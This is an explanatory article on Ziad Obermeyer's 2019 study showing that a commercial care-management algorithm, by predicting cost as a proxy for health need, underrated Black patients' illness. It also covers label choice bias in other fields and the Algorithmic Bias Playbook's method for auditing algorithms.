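# Ziad Obermeyer on label choice bias in predictive algorithms

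## The 2019 study of a care-management algorithm

Ziad Obermeyer is an emergency physician and an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley. KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026) describes his research as applying AI to clinical decisions and medical discovery. He argues that many biased algorithms accurately predict the wrong thing. This argument goes back to a study of one commercial algorithm that he published in *Science* in October 2019 with Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan.

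The algorithm helped American health systems choose patients for care-management programs, which give people with complex health needs extra nursing, extra primary care appointments and help with coordinating their treatment. These programs are expensive, so a hospital can offer places to only a few of its patients. Ideally it would choose those who would benefit most, but medical records don't show who they are. The hospital would have to estimate how each patient's coming year would go with the program and without it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues explain that health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. This replaces a hard causal question with the easier task of predicting who will need the most care next year.

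By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The *Science* paper does not name the algorithm it studied. *Wyden Statement at Finance Committee Hearing on AI in Health Care* (2024) identifies the developer as Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, and PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identifies the product as Impact Pro.

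### How the algorithm worked

A developer trains an algorithm like this one on the records of past patients, which must include both features and a label. The *features* are the data the algorithm uses to make its prediction, and the *label* is the recorded variable it is trained to predict. Here the features were age, sex, type of insurance, diagnosis and procedure codes, medications and detailed costs, all from one year of insurance claims. They did not include race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

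The algorithm learned which patterns in one year's claims tend to come before high spending in the next. It used those patterns to give each current patient a *risk score*, and the hospital ranked patients by that score. Anyone above the 97th percentile automatically became a candidate for enrollment. For anyone above the 55th, the hospital sent the patient's primary care doctor background information and asked whether the program might help. Final enrollment also depended on those doctors and on administrative eligibility rules.

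The program exists to help people with great health needs, but no dataset has a variable called "future health needs", as Obermeyer (2024) told the Senate Finance Committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*. Developers therefore use a *proxy*, a measurable variable in place of one that nobody records directly, and here the proxy was cost. Cost is in every claims database and needs no cleaning, and sick people generally do cost more, as Obermeyer acknowledged when he explained the choice in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Saving money is also one of the program's purposes. The choice was ordinary. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, it scored them by how well they predicted cost.

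### The data

Obermeyer and his colleagues studied all primary care patients at one large academic hospital who were covered by risk-based contracts between 2013 and 2015. Under such a contract, the hospital bears part of the loss if its patients' care costs more than planned. Using the race that patients had reported to the hospital, the researchers counted anyone who identified as Black as Black, and counted people as White if they identified as White and gave no other race or ethnicity. That left 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Many appear in more than one year, so the data cover about 100,000 patient-years. The average patient was 51 years old. About 71% had commercial insurance, and the rest had Medicare, the federal program that mainly covers people over 65.

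White patients in the study outnumber Black patients by about seven to one. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who had no part in the study, told Scientific American that the imbalance was not a problem because it reflects the data that exist. The sample of six thousand Black patients is also large enough for the comparisons that follow.

Obermeyer and colleagues had unusually broad access to data. Companies generally keep such algorithms to themselves, so outside researchers have to probe them with test cases, and can document a disparity but mostly have to guess at its cause. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's features, scores and label, as well as each patient's later diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings from the hospital's electronic records. These health records mattered most, because insurance claims alone would have shown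 only costs, which differed very little between Black and white patients with the same score. The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the analysis.

### Equal scores, unequal health

There are many definitions of a fair algorithm, and no algorithm can in general satisfy all of them at once. The authors chose one that fits how the hospital used the score. If two patients with the same score get the same treatment, then the same score ought to mean the same thing for both. This property is *calibration across groups*: people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. In symbols,

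E[Y | R, B] = E[Y | R, W],

where R is the risk score, Y is an outcome, B and W stand for Black and White patients, and E is an average. The formula does not settle what Y should be. The authors ran the test with health as Y, and then ran it again with cost.

The main measure of health was the number of chronic conditions a patient had active in a given year. At the 97th percentile of the risk score, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 such conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients with the same score.

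Clinical measurements also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their glycated hemoglobin, a measure of diabetes control over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier trials and long-term studies, Obermeyer and his colleagues estimate that differences of this size correspond to differences in overall mortality of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for glycated hemoglobin. Black patients also had worse kidney function, more severe anemia and higher cholesterol. These results are a useful check on the count of conditions, because that count depends on diagnoses, and people who see doctors less often tend to receive fewer of them. If that distorted the count here, it probably hid some illness among Black patients. Blood tests are less prone to this problem, though a hospital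 has results only for the patients it tested.

The algorithm's score helped to decide who entered the care-management program, and the program may change participants' health and spending. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks and ruled out a large effect on their health measures. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues returned to the question for spending in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) and found that cost has different error rates as a measure of need for people in the program. Among patients whose medical need was not high, cost wrongly indicated high need for 64% of those enrolled, against 37% in the whole population. They think closer supervision generates extra bills. This is a fair objection to treating cost as a proxy with a single error rate. But only 1.3% of the study's observations came from enrolled patients, and the error rates for everyone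 else are almost identical to those for the full population, so the program's effect on spending can hardly explain a gap that appears across the range of scores.

The algorithm did pass the test on cost, since Black and White patients with similar risk scores had similar costs the following year. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. When the study came out, UnitedHealth Group thanked the researchers for their "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost", as Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reported. The company read the result correctly, and an auditor who checked the algorithm only against cost, the label it was built to predict, would have found almost nothing wrong.

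### Why an accurate cost prediction was biased on health

The two results are consistent because Black patients cost less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and his colleagues found an average difference of $1,801 a year. When they matched patients on their particular illnesses, not just the number, the difference was $1,144.

A simplified model shows what follows. Suppose that the yearly cost of a White patient with H conditions is f(H), which rises with H, and that a Black patient with the same conditions costs less by a fixed amount d. Now take a Black patient and a White patient with the same expected cost, and so with the same score from a perfect cost predictor. Then

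f(H_B) − d = f(H_W).

So f(H_B) is greater than f(H_W), and the Black patient must have more conditions. If d is $1,801 and each additional condition adds $2,000 (a made-up figure), the difference is 0.9 of a condition. Actual spending varies far more than this, but as long as one group costs less at every level of illness, its patients will be sicker on average than other patients with the same predicted cost.

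Better engineering would not have reduced the bias as long as the label stayed the same, because a more accurate model of spending would have reproduced the spending gap more closely. Leaving race out of the features did not help either, since the gap was in the label.

Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain why less money was spent on equally sick Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues draw on earlier research to suggest two broad reasons. One is poverty, which is more common among Black patients and keeps people from getting care even when an insurer will pay for it. Patients may live far from the clinic and have no car, have no time for an appointment because of a job or small children, or not know that a symptom needs medical attention.

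The other channel is race itself, through discrimination or the doctor-patient relationship. The best evidence Obermeyer and his colleagues cite is a trial in Oakland, California, in which Alsan, Garrick and Graziani randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White primary care provider. Patients took up significantly more recommended preventive care when the provider was Black. Other studies document lower trust in the health system among Black patients, which some researchers trace to the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. Psychologists have also found that physicians judge Black patients differently, for instance in how much pain they think a patient can tolerate.

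The 2019 study's data cannot show how much of the $1,801 each of these causes accounts for, and Obermeyer and his colleagues do not try to estimate it. But the pattern of spending suggests that Black patients received care late. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. In the sample as a whole, they made fewer outpatient visits a year than White patients (4.3 against 4.9) and nearly twice as many emergency visits (0.35 against 0.19).

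### The swapping simulation

The most quoted numbers from the study concern how the gap affected which patients the algorithm put forward. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. That was already more than their share of the sample, about 12%, so a hospital that compared only the two percentages would have been reassured. Obermeyer and his colleagues asked how large the share would be if Black and white patients with the same score were equally healthy.

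The researchers calculated this by swapping patients across the threshold. They compared the number of chronic conditions in a White patient just above it and a Black patient just below it. If the White patient was healthier, the Black patient replaced them on the list. The researchers repeated this with the next pair until the White patient at the margin was no healthier than the Black patient. At the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, and they raised it at every threshold above the 50th percentile. NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary from the foundation that funded the research, explains the procedure in much the same way.

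The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation, not a retrained model, though Obermeyer and his colleagues write in the abstract that "remedying this disparity" would produce it. When they did retrain models on other labels, the Black share rose by much less. One reason is that the simulation swaps patients based on the conditions they turned out to have, information no algorithm has in advance. Another is that the swaps go only one way. A sick Black patient below the line can replace a healthier White patient above it, but a sick White patient below the line is never moved above it. The figure is therefore better read as a measure of how big the gap was at the point where the hospital made its decision, not as the share that would result from ranking everyone by illness.

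### Limits of the study

These findings come from one academic hospital, though the manufacturer later repeated the analysis on its own national data and confirmed the gap. The patients all had insurance and a primary care doctor, so the study doesn't cover people without either, for whom the difference between the care they need and the care they get may well be greater.

The choice of health measure can also be disputed. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* relies mainly on a count of conditions, and *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020) points out that removing bias on one measure of health does not guarantee removing it on others. This matters more for any attempt to fix the algorithm than for the finding that it was biased, since the blood tests and blood pressure readings agreed with the count.

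Patient privacy prevents outsiders from checking the original records, so Obermeyer and his colleagues released a synthetic dataset that imitates the statistics of the real one. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, converted the dataset's cost-based scores into predictions of the number of chronic conditions. The predictions were almost exactly right on average, at 1.35 conditions against an actual 1.36, but they fell short by 0.65 of a condition more for Black patients than for White patients. Part of this gap arose because 49% of Black patients' patient-years, against 33% of White patients', belonged to a group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, for whom the predictions were too low regardless of race. Within that group, the shortfall was still 0.61 of a condition larger for Black patients. Because the data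 are synthetic, the exact sizes describe the released file and not the hospital's patients.

The study's main analysis compared only two racial groups. It counted everyone who identified as Black as Black, whatever other identities they reported, so it could not show whether patients with more than one racial or ethnic identity fared differently. In his 2024 testimony, Obermeyer extended the finding to poorer, rural and less-educated patients, arguing that they too get less care than they need. The same mechanism probably affects these groups, but he and his colleagues did not test this in 2019.

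## What label choice bias is and where else it occurs

In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for hospitals, insurers and regulators, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) give the fault in the care-management algorithm a general name, *label choice bias*. They distinguish an algorithm's *ideal target*, what it should predict given the decision it informs, from its *actual target*, the label it does predict. Label choice bias is bias between groups that arises because the actual target differs from the ideal target by different amounts for different groups.

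Write Y for the label, Y* for the ideal target and R for the risk score, and call the two groups A and B. An algorithm with label choice bias can be perfectly calibrated across groups for Y, as the care-management algorithm nearly was for cost, while people with the same score still differ on the thing that matters for the decision:

E[Y* | R, A] ≠ E[Y* | R, B].

To see where the difference comes from, put both variables in the same units and let D = Y* − Y, the amount by which the label understates the ideal target. At any given score the label has the same average in both groups, so it cancels, and

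E[Y* | R, A] − E[Y* | R, B] = E[D | R, A] − E[D | R, B].

The gap between the groups equals the difference in how much the label understates each group's need. Even a crude label therefore causes no bias of this kind if it understates need by the same average amount for both groups.

A hypothetical hospital admits patients to its program if their predicted cost is at least $7,500. Patients in group A cost $2,000 per chronic condition. Patients in group B get less care for the same illnesses, so they cost $1,500 per condition. The algorithm predicts every patient's cost exactly.

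| Active chronic conditions | Predicted cost, group A | Predicted cost, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 4 | $8,000 (admitted) | $6,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 (admitted) | $7,500 (admitted) |

A patient in A qualifies with four conditions, while a patient in B needs five, even though every prediction is perfect. If a patient in A and a patient in B both have a score of $6,000, both will cost $6,000, but the patient in A has three conditions and the patient in B has four. Moving the threshold doesn't remove this gap. If the hospital lowered it to $6,000, patients in A would need three conditions and patients in B would need four.

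In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) define a label as biased if it matches the ideal target at different rates in different groups. This definition suits labels with categories, such as sick and healthy, but it misses some cases. Suppose the label is wrong for 10% of each group, but all the errors in group A count healthy people as sick, and all the errors in group B count sick people as healthy. The match rates are equal, but the label plainly favors A in any program for the sick. The averages above work better here because they reflect the direction of the errors. Li and colleagues are right, though, that data alone can never reveal this bias, because someone first has to decide what the label was supposed to represent.

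### Similar problems with different causes

The Playbook contrasts label choice bias with a fault in the pulse oximeter, a device that estimates blood oxygen from the light that skin absorbs. Sjoding and colleagues found in 2020 that the device missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. The oximeter has the right target, but Obermeyer and colleagues think it misses that target for Black patients because its developers worked mainly with data from White patients. An auditor can find this kind of fault by comparing the device's readings with actual blood oxygen levels in each group, and more representative data should reduce the fault.

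Collecting more data doesn't fix a badly chosen label, and it can do harm. Li and colleagues showed this with records from the 1994 US census, where the label is whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. About a third of the men did, compared with a tenth of the women. The researchers supposed that income was being used as a proxy for what people deserve to earn given their skills. They simulated that ideal target by relabeling randomly chosen low-earning women as deserving more than $50,000 until the rates for men and women matched. Then they trained a model with a method that chooses new records partly by how much they are expected to improve its fairness. The model predicted recorded income more accurately for women than for men, and the gap narrowed as the researchers added data. But it was less accurate for women when judged against the simulated target, and that gap widened.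 The experiment shows that a fairness method can help the wrong group if nobody questions the label, but it can't show how badly income misrepresents women's skills, because the equal rates are an assumption.

Li and colleagues also discuss the pulse oximeter, but they treat it as an error in recording the right variable. In their example, a model learns to adjust ventilators using oximeter readings as the label, and those readings are less accurate for Black patients. Both classifications are valid, because the device is the algorithm in one case and the source of the label in the other. A better sensor would fix the recording error. Better records would not have fixed the care-management algorithm, because its cost data were already accurate but did not measure health.

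Sometimes an earlier decision determines whose outcomes can be observed. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) discusses this problem, usually called *selective labels*, using bail as an example. A court can observe whether a defendant is re-arrested before trial only if a judge released that defendant. The label may be the right one, but it is missing for everyone the judge detained. The problem becomes label choice bias when a developer fills in the missing values, for instance by counting patients who were never tested for diabetes as not having it.

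### Choosing a label and measuring it

Obermeyer's account of the cause has shifted. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), a conference abstract on the care-management study, attributes the bias to "the choice of labels, not their measurement". It says the choice reflects a conflict of aims, because a cost predictor serves health systems, which care about cost, while society also cares about health. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) instead describe algorithms that predict "mismeasured proxy variables".

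Both descriptions can be true of the same label, since cost measures spending accurately and health poorly, but they suggest different remedies. If the problem is poor measurement, the developer needs a better measure of health. If the health system wanted to predict cost all along, it may have little use for such a measure until someone changes what it gets paid for. In slides for a talk, Obermeyer's co-author Mullainathan (2021) suggested an explanation between the two. He called the label only the "proximal cause" and said the developers had chosen cost because people often treat health and the use of health care as the same thing.

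The Playbook's best-known comparison is between an algorithm and a genie. A man tells the genie that he wants to be rich, and the genie calls him Rich and asks for his second wish. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that algorithms are just as literal, and that this one predicted cost because its developers told it to. The comparison fits that kind of misunderstanding, but it fits less well where the buyer of an algorithm wanted to save money, as the 2019 abstract supposes.

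The idea that choosing what to predict can introduce unfairness is older than the *Science* paper. Samir Passi and Solon Barocas published "Problem Formulation and Fairness" at the same January 2019 conference as the abstract. Problem formulation is the stage at which a team turns a broad goal into a variable that an algorithm can predict, and they argued that this choice has ethical consequences. The Playbook cites them for the point that a target reflects its makers' values. Obermeyer and his colleagues contributed a case in which they measured the bias.

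### Elsewhere in health care

The Playbook lists other health care algorithms whose actual and ideal targets differ. Some clinics, for example, predict which patients will miss an appointment and use the prediction to plan their schedules. The label is any missed appointment, but Obermeyer and colleagues give the ideal target as a *voluntary* no-show, because some patients face barriers that keep them from visits they wanted to make. Whether they are right depends on how the clinic uses the score. Any missed appointment is a good label if the clinic only wants to know which slots will be empty, but the reason for the absence matters a great deal if the clinic gives worse appointments to patients it expects to miss visits.

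Other algorithms are meant to choose patients for preventive care by predicting the onset of a disease such as heart failure or kidney failure, but they actually predict whether a doctor or hospital will send an insurer a claim with the code for that disease. Whether this happens depends on the disease, but also on how good the doctor is, how the hospital bills and what insurance the patient has. A patient with undiagnosed heart failure counts as healthy both when the developer trains the algorithm and when an auditor checks it against billing codes.

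The list also includes a mobility score that hospitals use to decide where patients should go after discharge. The score may correctly show that two patients move equally well, but the poorer one will find it harder to manage at home. The same score therefore has different practical implications for rich and poor patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues rate the risk of bias as high in all three cases. These ratings are hypotheses for an organization to test, and the Playbook reports no measured gap between groups for any of the three. They are plausible, especially the one about billing codes, but less well supported than the care-management result.

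In his 2024 Senate testimony, Obermeyer applied the same reasoning to software that insurers use to deny claims. If human reviewers unjustly denied underserved patients in the past, he argued, an AI system that learns from their decisions will keep denying such patients "unless we can re-align AI with our society's goals". He relied on an investigation by the news outlet STAT and had not analyzed the products himself, and he did not tell the senators which variable they predict. His argument holds only if past denials are the label or at least shape it. Even then, this case would differ from that of the cost algorithm, because a denial is one person's judgment of another and may be prejudiced. Li and colleagues call this problem *human labeling bias*.

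### Credit, crime and hiring

Bembeneck, Nissan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, a Brookings Institution article, that label choice bias can arise beyond health care, in any industry where organizations cannot record what they care about. Lenders, for example, have no variable called "creditworthiness", and courts have none for a person's propensity to commit crime. The Playbook reports that its authors found the bias to be common in later work on financial technology and criminal justice. It gives no results from that work, so the evidence for these fields has to come from other researchers.

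Credit is the weakest example. The Brookings article names income, employment and demographics as what lenders measure in place of creditworthiness, and the Playbook names income. But lending algorithms normally use these as features, and the label is usually whether the borrower defaulted, which is close to what a lender wants to know. A model may be unfair for other reasons, but using income as a feature doesn't give it label choice bias. Default could still be a biased label, for instance if lenders were quicker to offer some borrowers extra time to pay, but Obermeyer presents no evidence of this. The more obvious problem is selective labels, because a lender learns about default only from people who got a loan.

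The independent evidence is much better for arrests. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, draw on two studies that estimated behavior independently of police records. In Seattle, Beckett and colleagues used surveys and field observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. They found that police concentrated on certain areas, which led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for White people who did. Cai and colleagues estimated speeding from mobile phone movement and found that the rate of speeding tickets still varied between neighborhoods after they adjusted for actual speeding.

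An algorithm that predicts arrests accurately can still misjudge which people are more likely to commit another crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person has probably committed fewer offenses, since each one was more likely to lead to an arrest. If where people live has little effect on whether they commit crimes, that person is also less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again, so the algorithm will rate them as the higher risk.

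It is harder to establish how much bias this puts into a real risk score. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had data on 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county, including later arrests. They had to simulate who offended again, because official data don't include crimes that nobody reports. Courts have nothing like the blood tests that Obermeyer and his colleagues could compare with the care-management score.

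The Playbook draws a parallel with a hiring case, *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that required new staff to be above a minimum height and weight. The prison system used size as a proxy for the strength the job required, without testing anyone's strength. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the Court found that this discriminated against women. The case is a good example of a bad proxy, because measuring height more accurately would not have helped a strong but short applicant. It is a less exact parallel to a label, because height and weight were hiring requirements and were not used to train a predictive algorithm. The prison system could also have tested applicants' strength when they applied, whereas a hospital cannot test a patient's health needs for next year.

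A closer match in hiring would be an algorithm that predicts supervisors' ratings as a proxy for job performance. Guerdan and colleagues list such ratings among the proxies in common use. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested how biased ratings affect a model in university admissions. They treated admissions officers' scores for 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, on a scale from 4 to 20, as correct. Then they raised men's scores by an average of b points, lowered women's by the same average amount, and trained a model on the altered scores.

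The model had no field for gender, but the text of the résumés, essays and letters gave gender away almost perfectly. To measure the bias, the researchers rewrote applications to look male or female and compared the predictions. In their data the male version's advantage comes to

−0.67 + 2b × 0.912.

The first number is the result with unaltered scores, which modestly favored applications that looked female. The factor 0.912 is how much the estimated probability that the applicant is a man rises, on average, when the application looks male instead of female. With b = 1, the male version gains about 1.15 points. With b = 2.5, a policy of admitting the top fifth of applicants would have admitted almost no women.

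Isley and colleagues put this bias into the data themselves, and their results suggest that the program's real decisions were not biased by gender. They also doubt the usual explanation for the most famous case in hiring, an internal Amazon tool that marked down résumés containing words like "women's". Most people attribute the penalty to biased hiring decisions in the training data, which would be a biased label. A model can also learn the same penalty from a fair label if it lacks some feature that matters for the job and is correlated with gender. There is good evidence that people who screen applicants can be biased. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers applications that were identical except for the name, and those with names that suggested a Black applicant got significantly fewer callbacks. An algorithm trained to predict callbacks like those would have a biased label. Their experiment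 doesn't show whether supervisors' ratings of people already in the job are biased to the same degree.

### How common it is

Obermeyer also claims that label choice bias is the most common cause of bias he encounters. In the Playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues call it "far more common" than failure to hit the right target. The Brookings article attributes "nearly all" of the bias its authors found after 2019 to biased proxies. They base this on work with dozens of organizations, including hospital systems, insurers, government agencies and software companies. But the Playbook doesn't report how many algorithms they examined or how many had each fault, so nobody else can check the ranking.

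These organizations are not a random sample either. Many came to Obermeyer's group for help, and the group was known for having found a bad label. The group may therefore have looked hardest at labels, and organizations with that problem may have been more likely to seek it out. Most of the work was also in health care, where billing records are more plentiful than direct measures of health.

The claim may still be right about algorithms already in use, because developers routinely test a model against its label. If they test each group separately, they will often notice that the model performs badly for a group with too little data, and they can fix that before release. A model with a badly chosen label passes the same test, so it is more likely to reach the market. This makes the claim plausible but doesn't measure how common the problem is. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also give no count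 for their even broader claim that label bias is present in "virtually all" real-world uses of algorithms. They use the term more widely, for any systematic error in the label, whether or not it falls more heavily on one group.

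## How to audit an algorithm for label choice bias

An organization can't detect label choice bias until someone decides what the label should represent, so the Playbook builds its audit around that decision. Obermeyer and colleagues ask an organization to list its algorithms, write down the ideal and actual target of each, screen the riskiest ones for bias, and retrain or suspend those that fail. A senior executive, called the *steward*, is responsible for the work.

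### Listing the algorithms and their targets

Listing the algorithms is hard because hospitals often have no central record of them and staff may not think of a tool as an algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore define an algorithm broadly, as any quantitative information that someone gives a decision-maker to inform a decision. This includes both a simple point score for the risk of death and a model trained on years of insurance claims. They suggest interviewing people across the organization and searching the health records for variable names containing words like "score", "risk" or "index".

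Even an algorithm's actual target can be hard to identify. In the Playbook's worked example, an auditor asks the head of a population health team which variable the team's "risk engine" predicts, and the head answers that it predicts risk. The auditor learns from the developer's promotional material that the tool predicts next year's total medical spending. To find the ideal target, the auditor asks what decision the score informs. The team uses the score to choose patients for a care-management program, so it should predict health needs that extra help could address. The auditor enters both targets in a table, notes how likely the mismatch is to harm one group, and screens the worst cases first.

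The auditor also has to choose which groups to compare, and many organizations don't record race. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest estimating it from surnames and addresses, which works better for group averages than for individuals. But mistakes in the estimate usually make a gap look smaller. If a fifth of the people in each estimated group really belong to the other, and these errors are unrelated to health, a true gap of 1 chronic condition shows up as 0.6.

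### The diagnostic graph

The usual check compares the score with the label within each group. It can show that an algorithm learned too little about some group, but an algorithm trained on a badly chosen label can still pass, as the cost predictor did in 2019. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) give another example in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, using data from the 2019 study. Models trained on each of three possible labels predicted that label about equally well for Black and White patients, even though the researchers judged two of the labels to be biased.

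The Playbook's screen plots the score on the horizontal axis and a measure of the ideal target on the vertical axis. The auditor sorts patients into bins by score, such as percentiles, and averages the measure for each group in each bin. This gives one line per group, ideally with 95% confidence intervals. If the lines coincide, a given score means the same level of need in both groups. If one line is higher, people in that group have to be sicker to get the same score.

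The gap matters most at the threshold where the organization makes its decision, and the auditor can test it there. Let M be the measure of the ideal target. Near the threshold, the estimated gap between groups A and B and its standard error are

gap = mean(M in A) − mean(M in B),

standard error = √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B),

where s is the standard deviation of M in each group and n is the number of patients. Suppose the gap is one chronic condition, as it was at the 97th percentile in 2019, and the standard deviation is 3 in both groups (a made-up figure). With 100 patients from each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.8 conditions. With 30 from each, it runs from −0.5 to 2.5, which includes zero. A small clinic could have the same bias as a large hospital and fail to detect it.

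Obermeyer and colleagues suggest comparing everyone above the threshold, for example the top 2% of scores. This can mislead if one group has more patients with very high scores. Suppose patients just above the threshold have five conditions and patients at the very top have eight, whichever group they belong to. If group A's patients are split evenly between the two levels, they average 6.5 conditions. If only a quarter of group B's are at the top, they average 5.75. The comparison shows a gap even though the same score means the same thing for everyone. It is safer to compare patients in a narrow band around the threshold, or to use a regression, which the Brookings article also recommends. One version is

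M = f(R) + βA + error,

where R is the score and A is 1 for people in group A and 0 for people in group B. Here β is the average gap between people with the same score.

### Emergency triage

For some decisions, such as emergency department triage, an average gap is not the main concern. Nurses sort arriving patients by urgency, and nearly every emergency department in the United States uses the Emergency Severity Index to do this. The index is a set of rules that combines the nurse's judgment with a prediction of how many of the department's resources the patient will use. A large academic medical center worried that resource use was a biased proxy for urgency, because it also varies with race and insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues helped the center test for this bias.

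Care-management programs have few places, so giving one to a patient who doesn't need it takes it from somebody who does. A quick first assessment in an emergency department uses few resources by comparison, and the team can still decide that the patient can wait. Missing a critical condition is much worse, so the researchers looked at *sensitivity*, the share of patients with a critical condition whom the index identifies. They asked emergency physicians and experienced nurses to list the conditions they would not want to miss. Physicians and data scientists then translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory studies and outcomes that they could find in the health records.

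The index was much better at catching critical conditions in White patients than in Black patients. The Playbook gives no figures, so it is unclear how serious the problem was. A gap in sensitivity also doesn't prove that the target is wrong. Suppose a score has two levels, and patients in either group have a 50% chance of a critical condition at the higher level and a 10% chance at the lower. The department quickly assesses only patients at the higher level. If 100 of 200 patients in group A are at that level, the department catches 50 of the group's 60 critical cases, or 83%. If only 20 of 200 in group B are at that level, it catches 10 of 28, or 36%. The gap arises because group B's critical cases are harder to recognize on arrival, even though the score means the same thing for both groups. To find out whether resource use caused the gap, an auditor also needs the diagnostic graph.

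### What to do when an algorithm fails

Obermeyer and colleagues first try retraining the algorithm on the measure that exposed the bias, and then redraw the graph with the new scores. Sometimes the records contain no suitable measure, and the organization has to collect one.

One of their partners wanted to offer diet and exercise programs to patients with diabetes. The common approach is to train an algorithm on all patients to predict who will have high glycated hemoglobin. But that treats anyone without a test result as healthy, including people with severe diabetes who can't get to a doctor. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 200 with high values, and doctors test a random 80% of one group but only 40% of the other. The records will show 160 high results in the first group and 80 in the second. An algorithm trained on those records will predict half the risk for the second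 group.

The partner instead trained the algorithm only on patients who had been tested. In this example, the rate among those patients is 20% in both groups. The partner then used the algorithm to predict values for everyone else and planned to send home testing kits to those at highest predicted risk. Early results suggested that the algorithm was identifying a disproportionate number of patients of color and people in lower-income neighborhoods. The Playbook does not report how many of them turned out to have high values.

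This is a sensible fix, but doctors don't test patients at random. Untested patients may differ from tested ones in ways the records don't show, so the predictions may be wrong for them. Home tests will reveal such errors among people with high predicted risk but will miss people whom the algorithm wrongly rates as low-risk. The partner could check for them by also sending kits to a random sample of the other untested patients.

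If nothing reduces the bias enough, the organization can stop using the algorithm. Even after an algorithm passes the screen, its performance can change when a hospital installs new imaging equipment or starts using an adult tool on children. The steward therefore keeps the list up to date, schedules new audits and makes sure staff can report concerns safely. A committee that includes clinicians, data scientists and patients gives advice. Since the steward works for the organization that chose the algorithm, Obermeyer and colleagues also suggest bringing in an outside auditor.

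### Biased measures of the ideal target

The main objection to this method is that nobody fully observes the ideal target, so the auditor has to replace one proxy with another. The new one may be biased too. A count of chronic conditions, for example, misses undiagnosed illness.

Let u be the average number of conditions that the records miss per patient at a given score. Then

measured gap = true gap − (u_A − u_B).

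Suppose group A has worse access to care, and the records miss 1 condition per patient in A and 0.5 in B. If A's patients really average 1.5 more conditions than B's, the graph will show a gap of 1. If they really average 0.5 more, it will show no gap. So when the records miss more illness in the underserved group, a visible gap is strong evidence of bias, but the lack of one doesn't rule bias out.

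Obermeyer and colleagues write that they "are not claiming there is no bias in these measures", but they argue that the measures are much less biased than cost. They recommend repeating the graph with as many of the measures as possible, as they did with blood pressure and laboratory values in the care-management case.

Using several measures of health works well when they are likely to err in different directions. Missed diagnoses make an underserved group look healthier than it is. Laboratory values can make it look sicker, if doctors test people with poor access to care only once they are quite ill. When both measures show the same gap, neither error can easily explain it. But people who never come to the hospital are missing from all these measures, and adding more measures from the same records won't fix that. The Playbook also gives no rule for what to do when the measures disagree.

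Care management algorithms are also hard to audit because the ideal target in the Playbook's table includes benefit from the program, which medical records don't show. A randomized trial could estimate the average benefit for each group, but no laboratory value can serve as a proxy for that benefit.

### Who chooses the ideal target

Obermeyer and colleagues also cite "Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making" (2021), by the economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe, to support the point that a target reflects its makers' values. Kasy and Abebe object that common definitions of fairness demand equal treatment only for people with the same "merit", and so accept whatever the decision-maker counts as merit and any inequality that follows from it. They argue that people should also ask who has the power to set an algorithm's objective, and how the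 algorithm changes inequality overall.

The objection applies to the diagnostic graph. An insurer could declare that the ideal target of its program is avoidable cost, meaning spending that better care might have prevented. An algorithm that predicted avoidable cost equally well for Black and White patients would then pass. The Playbook allows avoidable cost as a label where it suits the decision. Kasy and Abebe also criticize fairness tests for ignoring inequality within groups. The graph has one line per group, so it could miss an algorithm that underrates poor patients of every race, unless the auditor also compares patients by income.

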